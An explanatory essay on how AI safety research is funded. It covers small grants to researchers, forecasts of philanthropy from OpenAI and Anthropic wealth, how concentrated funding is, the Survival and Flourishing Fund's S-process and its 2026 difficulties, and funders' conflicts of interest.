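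Finally, a donor can ask whether the fund would return or redirect a gift after a change. EA Funds' global health fund once supported One for the World, an organisation that raises money for other charities. Such work had seemed to fall outside the scope published on the fund's page. Staff were rewriting the scope to include it, but approved the grant before publishing the new wording. After a donor complained, a member of staff apologised, said the team should have published the new scope first, and offered refunds to anyone who felt misled.

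The donor didn't want a refund, but pointed out that another page on the same website still listed only direct work. Refunds are easiest before the fund has spent the money. A donor who has claimed tax relief on the gift may have to repay some of that relief if the gift is refunded. For a large gift, it is safer to agree in writing beforehand what the fund will do with any unspent money if its scope or managers change.

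## How do these choices shape the research field?

A fund's scope and methods affect the people who want to work on AI safety, as well as the fund's donors. Someone with a promising idea and no employer may need only a few months' salary, but a funder set up to give away millions can't easily make a grant that small.

### Who pays for a first grant?

In late 2024, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said that without the fund, someone who needed $50,000 for AI safety work would have few places to apply. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants were mostly in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or the low millions. Other programmes opened only at certain times of year or expected a long track record. Manifund accepted small proposals, but applicants had to make them public, and no funder was obliged to read them.

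The manager estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten person-years of work, which might support five to ten people moving into the field and two to five experienced independent researchers. As evidence that such grants mattered, the manager suggested that readers search for the names of junior researchers they respected alongside the fund's. This test leaves out people who took a grant and then left the field, and readers can't tell from it who would have entered the field without one. Applications are better evidence of demand. Usually more than two-thirds of each group in MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, applied to the fund for money.

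The fund's recorded grants then fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025. At the manager's rate of $100,000 a person-year, that pays for about 12 full-time people, down from 50 or 60. The fund's public database omits more than 100 past grants, but Manifund found that it exactly matches a second EA Funds count for 2025, so the fall is probably real.

Other funders have since put more money into grants of this size than the Long-Term Future Fund did in its best years. BlueDot opened its career-transition grants in May 2026 and had made 95 by 1 November, worth $5.65 million in total, or about $59,000 each. Its smaller "rapid grants" average about $3,000. One of Manifund's regrantors leads the Falcon Fund, which offers $25,000–150,000 and aims to decide within a week. The 33 projects that grantmaking.ai supported in the summer got about $30,000 each.

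The manager had warned in 2024 that proposed replacements for the fund tended to fail early or have a narrower scope. BlueDot's largest programme is narrower because it pays people to switch into AI safety or biosecurity, so it doesn't cover a researcher who has already worked independently for three years and wants to continue. Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund both accept such applicants, but neither has published a list of grants yet, so it's unclear how many they support.

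### Are organisations scarcer than money?

EA Funds designed the Transformative AI Fund around the claim that the field will soon have more money than its organisations can spend. A field's absorptive capacity is how much money its people and organisations can put to good use in a given time. Donors can't raise this capacity quickly, because a new group has to find staff and learn to manage them before it can use a large grant.

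EA Funds wants to spend early so that organisations exist when the expected money arrives. Its precedent comes from global health, where Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 support for charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, partly to create projects that later donors could take over.

The forecast of new money comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of wealth from AI companies:

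| Pool | How she estimated it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate of $20–40 billion, adjusted for a higher share price | about $60 billion |

She then assumed that the owners would want to give away 10% a year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the rate rose to 15%, the annual total would be about $110 billion, which she rounds to $100 billion. She calls this napkin math and describes the figure as what donors would intend to spend if they found enough projects they liked.

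Her figure for employees looks cautious. The older estimate was based on a $350 billion valuation of Anthropic, and scaling that estimate up in proportion would give $51–103 billion.

The 10% is harder to defend. Ransohoff points out that foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year on average, and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money people have already given to charity) pay out 20–25%. But a speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* noted that the wealthy have tended to give only about 1–1.5% a year, including during earlier campaigns to get them to give more. The higher rates apply to money already in a foundation or fund, while the lower one applies to fortunes that the owners still control. Most of the Anthropic founders' $90 billion was still under their control when Ransohoff wrote.

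The founders have pledged that money, but pledges can take a long time to become grants. Two advisers to technology donors wrote in Fortune (2026) that follow-through on the Giving Pledge, in which rich people promise to give away most of their wealth, "looks underwhelming" after more than a decade. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* adds that much of the money may sit in donor-advised funds.

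The OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion already belongs to a charity, so it doesn't depend on anyone's pledge. At the estimate's assumed rate of 10%, the foundation would give $22 billion a year. Its goal for one year is $1 billion, less than half of 1% of its stake, and that includes grants approved but not yet paid. By late September 2026 it had paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation may give much more once it can sell shares easily, but it is the largest pool in the estimate and currently the furthest below the assumed rate.

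Ransohoff's total also covers every cause. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a tenth of the new money goes to AI safety:

| Share of the $370 billion given each year | All causes | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.7 billion | $370 million |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $1.85 billion |
| 10% | $37 billion | $3.7 billion |

The funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. On these assumptions, giving at half of Ransohoff's rate would double the field's money, while giving at 1% would increase it by a fifth. Some of this money would not be new, since the bulletin already includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. EA Funds' claim that organisations are scarcer than money is therefore plausible if donors give at anywhere near the rate foundations do, but doubtful if they give at the rate rich people usually have.

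People disagree about whether enough organisations exist to use very large philanthropic budgets. Ransohoff calculates that $50 billion a year would pay for 5,000 think tanks the size of the Institute for Progress. A technology founder and the head of a career-training charity replied in Fortune (2026) that nonprofits do have the talent, speed and ambition to use money on this scale. This is a good reply for job training, where many experienced charities could grow, but a weaker one for AI safety, which has far fewer of them.

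Rapid growth in funding can end suddenly. When the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped growing after it had doubled, laboratories came under pressure to cut staff. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the NIH cut the number of its own principal investigators, the scientists who lead its research groups, by 9%. The article draws on the economic idea that the best speed of expansion depends on the cost of adjusting. If a laboratory hires 20 people for a two-year boom and then dismisses them, it has paid twice over for recruitment and training and may have discouraged them from working in the field. Funders who expect a large increase in money but aren't sure of it could reduce this risk by giving fewer groups longer grants.

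### What does it cost to change a researcher's topic?

A request for proposals attracts people who already work on something close to its topic. To attract others, the funder has to pay them enough to make up for the time spent learning a new subject while their old expertise goes unused.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated this price for US health research, using the NIH's calls for work on particular topics. The American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* explains that he used data from 2002 to 2009 to compare the wording of each call with the summaries of papers scientists had already published. He treated a scientist's work as closer to the topic when the two texts shared more words. His model of who applies also accounted for competition, since a scientist may accept an unfamiliar topic if few rivals are likely to want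 it.

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reports that in an early version of the paper, moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies that the usual amount was about $333,000. The summary of the published version omits these figures but still reports large switching costs.

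Targeted calls may still be worth more than their extra cost, because Myers found in the published version that the scientists who pursued them seemed to be more productive. His comparison relied on how the NIH sorts applications. He explains in an appendix that reviewers judge applications by scientific field, but applications compete for money within the institute for a particular disease, so two applications could have the same reviewers but compete for different budgets.

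Schmidt Sciences spread just over $10 million across 27 projects in its first AI safety programme, an average of about $370,000 each. If the NIH figures applied, that would be too little to get an established professor to change topic very much, and most of the money would go to people already working on similar topics. Changing topic may cost less in AI, though. A biologist who does so may need new equipment and new animals, while a machine-learning researcher can often study safety with the same models and computers as before.

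Students who haven't chosen a topic have the least to give up, so a $59,000 career grant could change a newcomer's direction more than $370,000 would change a professor's. But a professor has students and a reputation, and may bring a whole group into the field.

A funder's mistakes also last because researchers find it hard to change subjects. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences issued a call for research on how AI models work internally. A student who starts a doctorate on the subject because of such a call may stay with it for years after the funder has changed its mind, and may later train others in it. Funders therefore need better evidence for a narrow call than its budget alone would suggest.

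### Universities and independent researchers

Schmidt Sciences and the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute runs with a pool of more than £27 million, direct their funding mainly to universities. A university can supervise newcomers and may keep paying a researcher when a grant ends. Funding through universities also limits who can apply. AI Forge, a US government programme on the control and interpretability of AI, takes applications only from American universities and offers about $1.5 million for a year. Someone working alone also can't apply to the AI training company Mercor, which pays its awards to the researcher's institution.

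Academic funders also tend to be slow. Schmidt Sciences closed two of its 2026 calls in May, with decisions due in the summer, but had announced no winners by 1 November. BlueDot, by contrast, takes an average of 12 days to decide on career grants.

Independent research looks cheaper. The $10 million that paid for 27 academic projects would cover about 100 person-years of independent research at the Long-Term Future Fund's rate. But an academic grant may support several students whose supervisor the university already pays, so the real difference in cost is probably smaller. Independent researchers also get less support. The fund's manager admitted that being a grantee could be a poor experience, and thought that trainees gained a lot from mentors and from belonging to an organisation. By 2024 the fund was moving towards mid-career people and those who already had some training.

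The two kinds of programme may not even support research on the same subject. The manager claimed in 2024 that Schmidt's programme for the science of AI safety explicitly excluded research on catastrophic risks. If so, a donor who cared about catastrophic risks could have seen the number of "AI safety" researchers rise without many more people working on those risks.

#### Does a wider scope take people away?

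An AI safety fund that adds biosecurity to its scope could draw people out of AI safety, or it could pay people who would not otherwise have worked on AI. Suppose it makes ten biosecurity grants, three to people who would otherwise have worked on AI safety and seven to biologists who would not. AI safety loses one person on balance if two of the biologists later move to testing whether AI systems can help someone make a pathogen, and gains one if four do.

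Myers's results suggest that established researchers are the least likely to leave, since a modest grant wouldn't make changing subject worthwhile. People with general skills, such as managers, policy staff and founders, can move more easily, and several of the field's funders say it lacks founders. A climate round like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) probably draws away few AI researchers, but a well-paid programme to start biosecurity organisations might attract some of the people whom AI safety funders also want to recruit. A fund can find out whether it is drawing people away from AI safety by asking applicants what they would do without the grant, though some will give the answer they think the fund wants.

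### How concentrated is the money?

Coefficient Giving expects to give $1 billion of the $1.85 billion in the bulletin's 2026 column, or about 54%. Economists sometimes measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding up the squares. Here the sum is 0.33, the same as for a field with three funders of equal size, although the table lists 13.

The 54% depends on forecasts. If $150 million of Coefficient's billion went to biosecurity and nothing else changed, its share would fall to about 50%. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, Coefficient's share would rise to 62%. Coefficient's share of all AI safety work is also smaller than its share of philanthropy, because the column leaves out the work that AI companies do themselves. The Long-Term Future Fund's manager believed in 2024 that the companies' own safety teams accounted for a large part of all technical research. Manifund's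 table also excludes the computing time, worth $250 million over five years, that the chip company NVIDIA promised in October 2026 to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents.

There are also fewer independent donors than funds. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Coefficient has supplied more than a third of the money that BlueDot has raised. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's 2026 main round, and Lightcone Commons expected about $5 million from him for its first round. An applicant who tries these four funders may therefore be asking for the same couple's money each time, although adding his gifts to SFF and Lightcone would raise the 54% only to about 56%.

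Their decisions can still differ, because different people advise on them. An evaluator at SFF can recommend a group that Coefficient's staff turned down, and Moskovitz may pay. But the funders can't offer protection if Moskovitz loses his fortune or decides he doesn't want to fund a whole line of work. By late 2024, Open Philanthropy had announced a similar withdrawal from several areas, for reasons that the Long-Term Future Fund's manager said had nothing to do with how much good they did. The manager hoped that a well-funded Long-Term Future Fund would step in, and the fund made 20 grants the next year.

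Staff move between funders too, and take their opinions with them. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The foundation had already hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to run its health grants, as the Associated Press (2026) reported. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on a Schmidt Sciences advisory board. These ties are almost unavoidable in a small field, and they help funders coordinate, but mistaken views can also spread through them from one funder to the next.

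### How the S-process divides a pool

SFF and Lightcone Commons use the S-process to stop a few people's opinions from deciding everything. The "S" stands for simulation. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes it, a round goes like this:

1. Each evaluator, whom SFF calls a recommender, estimates how much good an applicant would do with its first dollars and how quickly the value falls as it gets more.
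2. Each funder does the same for the evaluators, estimating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct some of the money.
3. A program lets the evaluators take turns. On each turn, an evaluator's money goes to whichever applicant they value most, given what the applicant has already received.
4. The evaluators see the simulated results, vote on which applicants to discuss, and change their estimates.
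5. The funders make final adjustments and decide what to pay.

Taking turns gives different results from taking an average. In this invented example, Ana and Ben each direct $100,000, and Ana goes first.

| Use of $100,000 | Ana's value | Ben's value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grant to X | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Second grant to X | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| First grant to Y | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| First grant to Z | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

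A committee that went by the average would fund X and Y. In the S-process, Ana pays for X. Ben also likes X, but a second grant to it is worth only 4 to him, so he pays for Z. Ana thinks Z is worthless but can't stop him. SFF designed the system this way to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator.

SFF's evaluators can differ widely. In the 2025 round, they recommended $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The three evaluators in the Freedom Track accounted for $1.56 million of that, and the six in the Main Track for $46,000. A committee that needed general agreement would probably have given the institute much less.

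The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since brought back some averaging. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes an extra, simulated evaluator that uses the mean of everyone's estimates. This evaluator directed $3.6 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total, and $10.4 million in 2026, about a sixth.

SFF's 2025 round also offered matching pledges, which pay out only if other people give too. They made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended. At a one-to-one rate, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have had to raise $1.39 million elsewhere to collect its full pledge. SFF hopes matching will bring in other donors and make the groups it supports less dependent on SFF. Matching works best for groups that already have supporters with money.

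The process can also keep two funders from paying for the same thing or from each waiting for the other, but it can't create more funders. Jaan Tallinn was the only funder in the 2025 round. Twelve people advised him, but he decided how much weight to give each of them. The Future of Life Institute had also paid into a round in late 2023, although Manifund calls the 2026 main round the first with more than one funder. In the 2023 round, the institute gave the Oxford China Policy Lab $252,000, while Tallinn's share of the recommendation was $1,000, so a second funder can matter a great deal to a particular group.

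The process also lets funders rely heavily on a few evaluators. For the 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a Main Track with six evaluators and $10–20 million, much larger than the Freedom Track. But the Freedom Track, with about a quarter of the evaluators, guided half of the money. The funders may have had good reasons for this.

#### What went wrong in 2026

One evaluator described that round in *SFF is very suboptimal*. The organisers had estimated that the work would take 30 hours, but it took far more. They asked evaluators to spend an hour looking over 150–200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. The forms were so long that this evaluator thought they had read none in full, and evaluators often relied on AI summaries.

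The evaluator also doubted that the numbers always reflected people's opinions. One colleague's estimates implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed them after the evaluator objected. This is a weakness of the method as well as the software, because an unsure committee member can express doubt in words, but the program requires a curve for every applicant and uses it even if the person drew it carelessly.

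Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) waited about five months for a decision. Nobody was responsible for following a group from one year to the next, and evaluators had little access to what professional grantmakers already knew. One evaluator guessed that SFF's grants did more than half as much good as a better system could have done with the same budget.

Another evaluator from the round agreed with all of this. Someone on SFF's side corrected several details in the comments, saying that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications and did divide the work. The number of applications had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year. Shorter forms might attract more careless applications. SFF had also already approved more than $8 million in quick grants in April and May for groups that couldn't wait. An applicant used to 100-page NIH forms found SFF's easy.

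More seriously, some applications got no money through SFF although evaluators had recommended them. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, acknowledged in September that it had declined to handle them. It doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. It had also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30–35 disputed grants, and later stressed that these organisations could not veto any.

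No single evaluator can block a grant in the S-process, but the organisation that runs it can. SFF has named four members of the outside panel, and three of them, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were recommended for SFF money in 2025. They know the field well, but they were commenting on groups that compete with them for the same funding.

### Money from AI companies and their staff

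All of the $370 billion in Ransohoff's forecast comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. If the forecast is even partly right, the field will increasingly depend on people whose wealth came from the companies it is meant to check.

Before the new money arrived, the Long-Term Future Fund's manager worried that researchers hoping for jobs at AI companies might hesitate to criticise them. The manager wanted at least some funders to pay for technical work outside the companies, and thought that most other large funders had real or apparent conflicts of interest because they had invested in AI companies or were friends with their leaders.

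The closest tie between a funder and an AI company is at the OpenAI Foundation. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs its AI resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI and still worked there when he took the post. A critic quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy compared the foundation with those that California created in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became businesses. The insurers' money went to separate foundations with their own governance, whereas OpenAI's foundation stayed tied to the company.

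Employees' personal giving is a weaker tie. An engineer who has sold her shares no longer gains when the company does well, though she may still share its outlook and have friends there. Someone who holds the shares and gives a few away each year has more reason to dislike a grant to a group that wants strict limits on AI. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. Coefficient's policy of giving away its own stakes in AI companies wouldn't remove its donors' financial interest in them.

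The Astralis Foundation avoids the problem by refusing money from the major AI companies and their employees. This policy protects its independence but excludes the $150 billion that Ransohoff attributes to Anthropic's founders and staff. By contrast, the Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as a government and several philanthropies. Combining their money makes it harder for any one company to steer the research, although the project hasn't published how much each backer gave.

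Even donors who never interfere may all run short at once. The Next Web links the expected growth in AI safety funding to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. If those shares fell sharply, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff would lose much of their money in the same month, and a group with three funders could find that all three relied on the same market. In 2022, people counting on grants from FTX's Future Fund lost that funding when a single donor failed.

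However, money that rises with AI companies' share prices may come at the right time, because the companies are likely to be worth most when AI is advancing fastest, which is probably also when safety work is most urgent. That helps only if the donors will pay for work that could slow the companies down. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants will be a good test of this because, once published, they will show whether it supports groups that criticise OpenAI.
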